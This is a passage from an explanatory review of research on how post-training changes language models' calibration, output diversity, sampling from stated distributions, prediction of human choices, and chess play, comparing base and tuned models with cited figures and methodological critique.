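The difference between the objectives also matters for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that, after pretraining or supervised tuning, models will be calibrated on questions like those in the training data. It doesn't predict calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't guarantee calibration on specialised tasks, which are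 by definition unlike most of the tuning data.

Total variation distance measures how far a model's answers are from a target distribution. For target probabilities $P(x)$ and observed shares $Q(x)$, it is

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If the target is 70/30 and the model gives the first answer every time, the distance is

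$$\frac{1}{2}\big(|0.7 - 1| + |0.3 - 0|\big) = 0.30$$

so 30 per cent of the answers would have to change. A coin flip would give 50/50 and a distance of only 0.20. A model can therefore score fairly well by spreading its answers evenly, even if it ignores the target.

### Forecasting by continuing a list of numbers

The first prominent sign of this problem came from forecasting. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned a series of measurements into text and had language models continue it. They rescaled the numbers, fixed the number of decimal places, dropped the decimal point and put commas between time steps. For GPT-3, they also put spaces between digits so that the model processed each digit separately. With two decimal places, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". Llama models already processed digits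 separately, and they forecast worse with the spaces.

For each forecast they typically drew 20 continuations, with no instruction. The median gave a single best estimate and the spread showed the uncertainty. They scored the whole set with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. It can be written as

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

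where $y$ is the actual value and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second term gives credit for spread. Imagine a bakery that sells either 10 or 30 loaves a day with equal chance. A forecast split evenly between 10 and 30 scores 5 whichever happens, while a forecast of exactly 20 scores 10.

Base models with higher scores on the knowledge test MMLU tended to forecast better. GPT-4 scored far higher on MMLU than GPT-3, but its forecasting error was much larger on a collection of eight real series. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, also mostly forecast worse than their base models.

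GPT-4's larger error is weak evidence about post-training. Gruver and colleagues suggest that one cause was its tokeniser, which made it hard to present numbers as single digits, and another was poor calibration after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-3 also started from different base models. The Llama 2 comparison avoids the tokeniser and base model problems, but it can't separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

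### Newer models and other prompts

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on newer models. Its 71 forecasting tasks come with text that the forecaster needs, such as a note that the series records solar power, which falls to zero at night. One kind of prompt had the model continue the numbers one value at a time, and the other instructed it to return all the future values in a set structure. The scores below are averages of an adapted CRPS, which gives extra weight to the period the text is about and penalises forecasts that break stated limits.

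| Model | Base, continuing numbers | Tuned, continuing numbers | Tuned, direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.236 | 0.539 | 0.286 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.910 | 1.974 | 0.290 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.995 | 1.937 | 0.463 |

When the models forecast by continuing a series of numbers, post-training doubled the error of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed the error of the other two models. A few very bad forecasts may account for much of the increase. When Williams and colleagues ranked all their methods on each task, Llama-3-70B's average rank worsened only from 6.5 to 8.2.

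The prompt mattered at least as much as the tuning. With a direct instruction, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B did far better than its base model did by continuing numbers, and the tuned Llama-3-70B came close to its base model. The best forecaster in the study was a tuned 405-billion-parameter model given a direct instruction. In these results, post-training therefore hurt performance mostly when models were prompted to continue numbers.

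A retest on physics supports this. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) had Llama 3 models continue series of numbers describing processes such as heat spreading along a rod. The tuned models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were less accurate than their base models, but the tuned model with 8 billion was not. Each series follows a fixed equation and has one correct continuation, so a failure to spread probability can't be the main reason for the smaller models' lower accuracy. Invalid output can't be the reason either, because the models could produce only three-digit numbers and commas. Post-training may have made the smaller models worse at continuing text that isn't a conversation.

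More recently, *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested forecasts of what happens after an intervention and found that frontier language models beat specialised forecasting models. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of post-training, but it does show that heavily post-trained models can forecast well with a suitable prompt.

### Adapting to new information in the prompt

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of base and tuned models on tasks with many valid answers. It covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. They include estimating an unknown distribution from a few draws, writing varied synthetic data, and predicting a person's survey answers from earlier ones. To do these well, a model has to start with several possibilities and narrow them down as the prompt provides evidence, rather than recall a fact, an ability the researchers call in-context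 steerability.

The study compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned versions from the same developers, so the results reflect post-training as a whole rather than instruction tuning alone. Each tuned model was tested with three prompt formats and only its best result was counted, which should have favoured the tuned models.

The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons, significantly more accurate in 7 and not significantly different in 33. (These counts add up to 75, which leaves one comparison unexplained.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models train for. On eight tests of general capability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 2 and made no significant difference in 13. The 35 losses therefore do not come from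 a general inability to use solved examples.

Accuracy can change little even when the probabilities become much worse. The table shows results for one task, predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the person's actual answer, and calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
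|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

After tuning, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but the model was far too certain when it was wrong. Its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

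Llama changed much less. Its tuned version was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five held-out multiple-choice tasks, while the tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base models on all five. The damage evidently depends on how the developer post-trains the model.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuned models have strong priors that a few examples can't override, or that they were trained too much on tasks with one right answer. They did not test these explanations directly, but an experiment with their own tuning method is relevant to the second.

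### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning is supervised tuning on many outputs from the same source instead of one approved answer per prompt. A hypothetical task is predicting how many minutes late a particular bus arrives.

1. The training text opens with a description of the task, such as "minutes late, the 8:10 bus".
2. Observed outputs follow in random order, perhaps 4, 0, 7 and 3. If a task needs an input for each output, such as a survey question, the input comes first.
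3. In a fifth of the sequences the description is missing, so the model has to work out the task from the outputs alone. The first output then doesn't count towards the loss, since nothing in the text could predict it.
4. Training lowers the loss on the outputs only. With description $z$, inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k)$$

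5. The model goes through the data only once, which limits how far it can memorise particular outputs.

When the model predicts the first delay, it has only the description, so the loss rewards it for spreading its probability over all plausible delays. By the tenth, it has seen nine delays, and the same loss rewards it for adjusting its estimate to this particular bus.

Sorensen and colleagues used Spectrum Tuning to train the three base models on 38,800 sequences, then tested them on tasks from separate sources. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, fell in two and stayed level in ten.

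They also measured how well the models matched known distributions and how many different valid answers the models produced. The table gives averages over the three families. The first column of scores is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, which is zero for a perfect match. The other columns give the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as generating synthetic data.

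| Model | Distance from target | Distinct answers, description only | Distinct answers, three examples only | Distinct answers, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tuned by its developer | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning, 38,800 sequences | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, 3,900 sequences | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Tuned on general capability tasks, 3,900 sequences | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 39.5 |

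Whether tuning hurts variety depends on whether the prompt has examples. When the prompt contained only a description, models tuned by their developers produced more distinct valid answers than base models, because most of what the base models wrote was invalid. Adding examples showed the base models what form the answers should take, and they then produced about twice as many distinct valid answers as the tuned models.

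The distances make the base models look better than they are in one respect. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled the valid part before comparing it with the target. Someone sampling from a base model would have to discard a lot of the output.

The last two rows test the proposed mechanism most directly. In both, the same base models had the same kind of supervised training on the same number of sequences, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Training on capability tasks increased their distance from the target distributions from 0.083 to 0.111, while training on Spectrum data left it almost unchanged. With three examples and no description, training on capability tasks also cut the number of distinct answers from 37.2 to 21.2. The content of the tuning data can therefore cause some of the damage by itself. The developers'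 tuned models were much further from the target distributions, at 0.228, so their larger datasets or later training stages must have added to the damage.

Spectrum Tuning also reached a distance of 0.069 when it started from the developers' tuned models, so this kind of damage seems fairly easy to repair. But the resulting models are not better assistants. On general capability tests, those built from base models scored about the same as the base models and below the developers' versions. On one set of open-ended chat prompts, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave more distinct valid answers than the base model or the developers' version. On another set, it did no better than the base model and often ignored requirements such as a word limit.

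### Sampling from a stated distribution

With surveys and stories, people can disagree about the right distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by stating the distribution in the prompt. For example, they asked a model 200 times to choose A with probability 70 per cent and B with probability 30 per cent.

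GPT-4o chose A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it chose B every time, so it was reading the instruction but treating it as a request for the likelier option. Raising the temperature can't fix this. The log-odds in favour of A were 14.75, or about 2.5 million to one, and bringing them back to 70/30 would take a temperature of

$$T = \frac{14.75}{\log(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

when the software allows at most 2. Yet when asked to write out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws, GPT-4o came within 0.03 of the target on average over five distributions, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time.

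GPT-4o has no public base version, so the comparison with base models used smaller open models. The table gives total variation distances after 200 answers to each request. The first two rows are calculated for two simple programs, one that picks every option equally often and one that always picks the most likely option. The mean also includes the result for a fair coin.

| Model | Uniform, 1 to 5 | 70/30 | Two peaks | Skewed, five options | Mean of five |
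|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Always the likeliest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
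| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen2.5's distances from the target distribution are the same as those of a program that always gives the most likely option. All three tuned models had a higher average distance than their base models, and a second set of runs gave the same ordering. The base models also sampled poorly. On average, they did no better than a program that picks every option equally often, although all three beat it on the 70/30 target. Much of their advantage over the tuned models came from spreading their answers across the options, and only some of it from following the stated probabilities.

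Llama improved on one target, 70/30, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after post-training. With 200 answers, that change is too large to be chance. In the Spectrum study, the tuned Llama was also closer to the target distribution than its base model on a task about random draws from an urn (0.086 against 0.124). This was the only improvement in 21 comparisons, although Sorensen and colleagues write that tuned models matched target distributions worse on every task. Neither study explains why Llama differs.

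### Testing each stage and scaling the weight change

The base models in this comparison got three solved examples in the prompt, while the tuned models got a chat template and no examples. Some of the gap could therefore come from the prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee dealt with this by changing the weights gradually and keeping the prompt the same. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added back a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

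$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The model is the base model at $\alpha = 0$ and the tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1.25$, the change from the base model is a quarter larger than the change training produced. The table shows the average distance over the five targets.

| Share of the weight change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
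|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance rose with the size of the weight change in both families, except over OLMo-2's first quarter-step. The probability of the model's most likely answer also rose, from 59 to 95 per cent for Qwen2.5 over the full range. With the prompt fixed, Qwen2.5 still showed about three-quarters of the gap it had with separate prompts, so most of the gap comes from the weights. The result at 1.25 times the weight change is less informative, because enlarging any weight change might damage a model. Scaling a change from ordinary pretraining in the same way would have been a useful control.

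The researchers tested whether further training causes the problem whatever its content. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and adds a great deal of pretraining, mainly on code. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, so more training alone evidently doesn't cause the problem. The instruction-tuned version reached 0.540.

Because the developers of OLMo-2 released the model after every stage, the researchers could also see where the distance grew:

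| OLMo-2 7B after | Average distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base) | 0.236 | |
| Supervised tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 | 0.031 |

### Supervised tuning and preference tuning

Supervised tuning alone can make a model worse at these tasks. OLMo-2 got worse before it had any preference tuning, and the drop was almost the same when the prompt stayed fixed. The tuned Mistral model also got worse, and its developer says it had supervised tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Spectrum experiment with capability data is further evidence of this.

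Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that how closely a model fits its tuning data also matters. In their own supervised tuning runs, models that fitted the data better wrote stories that varied less in features such as setting and genre, and so did models tuned on more examples. Among released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories, possibly because larger models fit narrow tuning data more tightly.

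Their remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each document starts with a short note on its topic and other features. During supervised tuning, the model still sees these notes, but they don't count towards the loss, so tuning changes the writing without directly training the choice of topic. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between the tuned and base models. The method requires changes to pretraining, so nobody can simply apply it to an existing model.

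Preference tuning seems to add to the loss, but the OLMo-2 figures don't show its effect alone, because it started from a model that supervised tuning had already changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, for several 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variation.

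| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning removed much more variety from the Instruct version than from Think, which had little left by that stage. The supervised data partly explains why. Think was trained on reasoning traces from only two other models. Instruct started from the supervised Think model and was then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which raised its variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's. Supervised tuning can therefore increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it.

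Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model did little harm on average, even though maximising expected reward favours a single answer. Its rewards did not cover all the tested tasks, and it barely changed the variety in creative writing. The effect could be large where a reward did apply, as on school mathematics problems, where the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct version removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety.

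Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because base models' answers differ partly in the mistakes they contain. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent of the reduction in variety remained among correct answers, so most of it came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent remained, so most of the loss was in the variety of correct answers.

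## When do tuned models predict human choices worse than base models?

Predicting human choices also calls for a distribution, because people who face the same offer choose differently. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games. The tuned models had typically had both instruction and preference tuning. The base models predicted these decisions better in games with several rounds, while the tuned models did better on isolated decisions.

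### Reading a prediction from the decision words

The decisions came from four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining (1,788 decisions).** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. The participant accepts or rejects.
- **Persuasion (3,180).** Over 20 rounds, a seller recommends products of varying quality, and the participant decides whether to buy.
- **Negotiation (1,182).** A buyer and a seller haggle over one item. The participant accepts, rejects or trades with somebody else.
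- **Repeated matrix games (3,900).** Participants play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, or of the Battle of the Sexes, where both want to coordinate but prefer different options.

The opponents were language models or strategies derived from one, although no participant knew this for certain.

An invented bargaining decision shows how the method works. Alice and Bob are dividing $10,000, and in round 3 Alice offers Bob $4,000. The prompt gives the rules, Bob's role and everything that has happened so far, and breaks off just where Bob's decision should appear. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.27 and "reject" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. Its prediction is

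$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.63} = 0.30$$

A decision counts as 1 if the real participant accepted the offer and 0 if they rejected it. A model's score is the correlation between its predictions and these values over all the decisions in a family of games. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation wins.

Correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accept. It does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate, so halving all of a model's predictions would not change its score.

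### Wins, filters and formats

Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a family of games if either model put on average less than 80 per cent of its probability on the decision words, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. These filters removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons.

| Games | Base wins : tuned wins | Without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 100 : 20 |
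| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 87 : 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 : 1 | 94 : 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 : 13 | 99 : 21 |
| Total | 213 : 22 | 380 : 100 |

The base models win clearly with or without the filters, but the filters raise their advantage from 3.8:1 to 9.7:1. The choice of filter matters most in persuasion. Among pairs that put enough probability on the decision words, the base models won 35 to 17, and the correlation filter then removed 13 of the tuned models' 17 wins.

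The prompt format explains part of the gap. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template. The base models' lead fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template, so most of the advantage must come from the weights. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten prompt wordings in bargaining and negotiation, and the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Four more wordings produced too few usable pairs, in some cases because base models gave little probability to the decision words when the prompt lacked its structured ending.

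Win counts give the same weight to a lead of 0.01 as to a lead of 0.5. The correlations for four of the larger pairs better show the size of the differences. Each cell lists the base model's correlation first and the tuned model's second.

| Pair | Bargaining | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
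| OLMo-2 32B | 0.19 / −0.23 | 0.17 / −0.23 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.80 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.42 / 0.02 | −0.29 / −0.32 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.23 / −0.07 | 0.24 / −0.13 | 0.51 / 0.34 | 0.77 / 0.74 |

The losses are often large in bargaining and negotiation but mostly modest in the matrix games. Among all models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap was 0.36 in bargaining, 0.43 in negotiation and 0.11 in the matrix games. But the base models were not good predictors either. At least one of the two models reached a correlation of 0.5 in only four of the 480 comparisons.

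Some tuned models' predictions correlate negatively with human choices, meaning the models tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted. Overconfidence alone would not normally cause this, because making every prediction more extreme doesn't change their order.

The reported p-value for the overall result, p < 10⁻⁴⁰, is too small because the test treats the comparisons as independent. Some pairs share a model, 32 of the 120 pairs belong to the Qwen family, and every pair was tested on the same decisions.

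### Where the tuned models won

Shapira and colleagues then tested the models on decisions with no earlier rounds. One set contained 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once. The tuned models predicted choices better than the base models in 57 of 71 valid comparisons, and did better overall in all 12 types of game. The other set contained 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 or an 80 per cent chance of $7, with a small payment otherwise. There, the tuned models did better in 62 of 90 comparisons. For both sets, the researchers correlated the predictions with the share of people who chose an option, rather than with individual choices.

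The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round, the tuned models led 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, the base models led 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Only the first-round lead in bargaining was statistically significant. The matrix games could not be tested this way, because every player faced the same situation in the first round.

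The size of the effect on one-shot games is doubtful. The appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model on these games, so no pair should have passed the 0.3 filter, yet the paper reports 71 valid pairs. If the listed figures are right, neither kind of model predicted these choices to any useful degree. The correlations for lotteries are much higher, but the tuned models' lead there depends partly on weak base models. In all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion parameters or more, the base model predicted lottery choices better.

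### Approval, theory or history?

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias". In preference tuning, people reward answers that seem fair, cooperative and sensible, so the tuned model learns to predict such behaviour. Over several rounds, players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges more than the tuned model predicts. In a single simple decision, people follow normative theory more closely, so the same bias improves the predictions.

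The evidence for the second half of this explanation uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models', so the tuned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium.

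However, people can approve of the opposite of what theory recommends. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, but a person rating answers would probably prefer cooperation. The tuned models won 57 to 14 on this type of game too. Moving closer to equilibrium is therefore weak evidence for a bias towards approved behaviour. Practice at solving textbook problems could also move models closer to equilibrium.

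Base models still predicted human choices better than tuned models in 100 of 106 comparisons when the prompt said that the player was selfish. This counts against a simple version of the approval explanation, in which tuned models do worse only because they predict nice behaviour by default. Base models also did better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human participant had decided, which suggests that the tuned models were not simply answering with their own choices. Tuned models could still have a bias that these instructions do not remove.

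Shapira and colleagues accept that familiarity may contribute to the reversal, since one-shot matrix games are common in textbooks. Familiarity alone doesn't explain why the tuned models predicted choices worse in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is just as famous, or why they predicted better in the first round of bargaining. Shapira and colleagues also argue against catastrophic forgetting, because a general loss of ability would not leave the tuned models better at predicting isolated decisions. The tuned models could still have lost a narrower skill.

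One such skill is learning from a person's earlier choices. From the second round on, the prompt usually shows what the participant has already done. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained models adapt less well to new evidence in the prompt, which would produce the same reversal without any bias towards approved behaviour. Replacing each participant's history with somebody else's would test this explanation. If the base models' lead disappeared, it must have come from using the participant's own history.

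*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a much larger dataset, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. The paper compares the probability that base and post-trained models gave to each response. Base models predicted the responses better in every domain, including economic games and risky choices, where Shapira and colleagues' results for lotteries would suggest the opposite.

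The history explanation could reconcile the two studies, because each prompt in the larger dataset contained the participant's whole session up to that point, so a choice between lotteries usually followed that person's earlier choices. The difference in scoring could also matter, since an overconfident model that ranks the lotteries well can have a high correlation and still give many real choices a low probability. Overconfidence does not fully explain Binz and colleagues' result, though, because the post-trained models were also worse at picking the participant's response.

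The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. They grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, which was tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its starting model did, even on new experiments.

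### Predicting survey answers

Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study of opinion polls as the most direct sign that tuning harms predictions of people. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared how well two versions of Llama 2 7B predict the way groups of Americans answer multiple-choice questions. The two versions were the base model and the chat model, which was tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study scored predictions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the scale of answers to match the survey.

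| Prediction | Before tuning on surveys | After tuning on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.109 |
| Equal chance for every answer | 0.178 | |

Before supervised tuning on surveys, the chat model was far worse than the base model, but the base model was hardly better than giving every answer an equal chance. Suh and colleagues found that the chat model put most of its probability on a particular letter, such as "A". That looks more like a problem with the answer format than a bias towards approved opinions. Supervised tuning on other surveys almost closed the gap on these questions, but not on questions from a different polling organisation (0.121 against 0.148). The comparison covers only one pair of models.

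Whether a base or tuned model predicts people's answers better can depend on how the researcher asks. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. In the first, the model answered many times as an individual respondent, and another model sorted its free-text answers into the survey's categories. In the second, the model stated the percentages for the whole population. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, where giving every option an equal chance scores 0.271.

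| Model | Base, as respondents | Tuned, as respondents | Base, stating percentages | Tuned, stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at playing respondents, but two of the three tuned models were better at stating percentages. When the models played members of different political, income and religious groups, the tuned models showed about twice the real differences between groups, and the base models showed about 70 per cent of them.

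Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found in *SimBench* that tuned models predict people substantially better when they state percentages than when researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters. In the results on games, Shapira and colleagues read every prediction from the decision words, so asking the tuned models for the percentage chance that a player accepts might shrink the base models' lead.

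Hu and colleagues compared tuned and base models on 20 datasets of human choices and opinions, testing each kind of model with the method that worked better for it. Tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters generally predicted people's answers better than their base models did. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 27.6 after post-training and 13.3 before it, on a scale where giving every answer equal probability scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 100. Tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues think this is because tuned models follow the instructions better but spread their probability too little across the possible answers.

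Agreement among people could thus also explain the reversal. Sorting the lotteries by how evenly people split on them would test this explanation. If the tuned models predicted worse than the base models on the evenly split lotteries, the important factor would be the spread of human choices rather than their closeness to theory.

### Games that reward unpredictability

Playing a game well is different from predicting how people play it. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that read their probabilities and always countered their most likely move, so the best defence was to choose at random. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

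| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Supervised tuning only (Tulu) | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Supervised and preference tuning (Tulu) | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Meta's own post-training | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

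Supervised tuning alone made the models slightly easier to beat in rock-paper-scissors and much easier to beat in hide-and-seek. The version with added preference tuning did even worse in all four columns. Performance fell in the same order in the stage-by-stage test of sampling from stated probabilities.

Despite these losses, tuned models may be no less like people than base models are. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. They also avoided repeats in lists of ten numbers, whereas a truly random list would most often contain three repeats. People also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so a tuned model might predict the numbers people choose well even though it generates random numbers poorly.

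West and Potts's poetry test is more relevant to the approval explanation. They had people compare four-line poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models on four topics. A base-model poem won on originality for every topic, but none won on pleasantness. People tended to prefer the pleasant poems (average rank correlation of 0.34), while originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). Training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems over original ones, as the approval explanation predicts. But there were only five poems per model on each topic, and the contest counted only the best poem, which favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality.

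## Is the ability lost, or does the tuned model fail to use it?

When a tuned model scores below its base model, training may have removed the ability from its weights, or the ability may still be there but the usual prompts no longer bring it out. If the ability is still there, a better prompt, a few solved examples or a different answer format should restore the score without changing the weights. If it is lost, only further training should restore it.

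One successful prompt shows that the tuned model still has the ability, but even a hundred failed prompts don't show that the ability is gone, because another might work. Improvement after further training is also ambiguous, since the training may have taught the skill afresh or only taught the model when to use a skill it already had. But if a hundred examples restore a skill that normally takes millions to learn, most of that skill must have been there already.

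### A text completer that could play chess

The best-known case is chess. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played at around 1800 Elo. Elo is a rating system in which a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should on average score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of the available points, so a lead of 200 points means about 76 per cent. The model readily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level rated 1700 and lost respectably at one rated 2000. Slatton had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play even at 1000, despite long prompts, descriptions of the board and written reasoning, and blamed the chat models' reinforcement learning from human feedback.

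In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) had the model predict the next move by continuing the text of an unfinished game. The game was written in PGN, the usual text format for recording chess games, under a header naming two famous players. Over at least a few thousand moves, the model never made an illegal one.

Chat models were much weaker. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo when correctly prompted. At the reported ratings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would win about 99 per cent of the points against ChatGPT. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model got the same prompt, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

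### Tuning, chess data or the interface?

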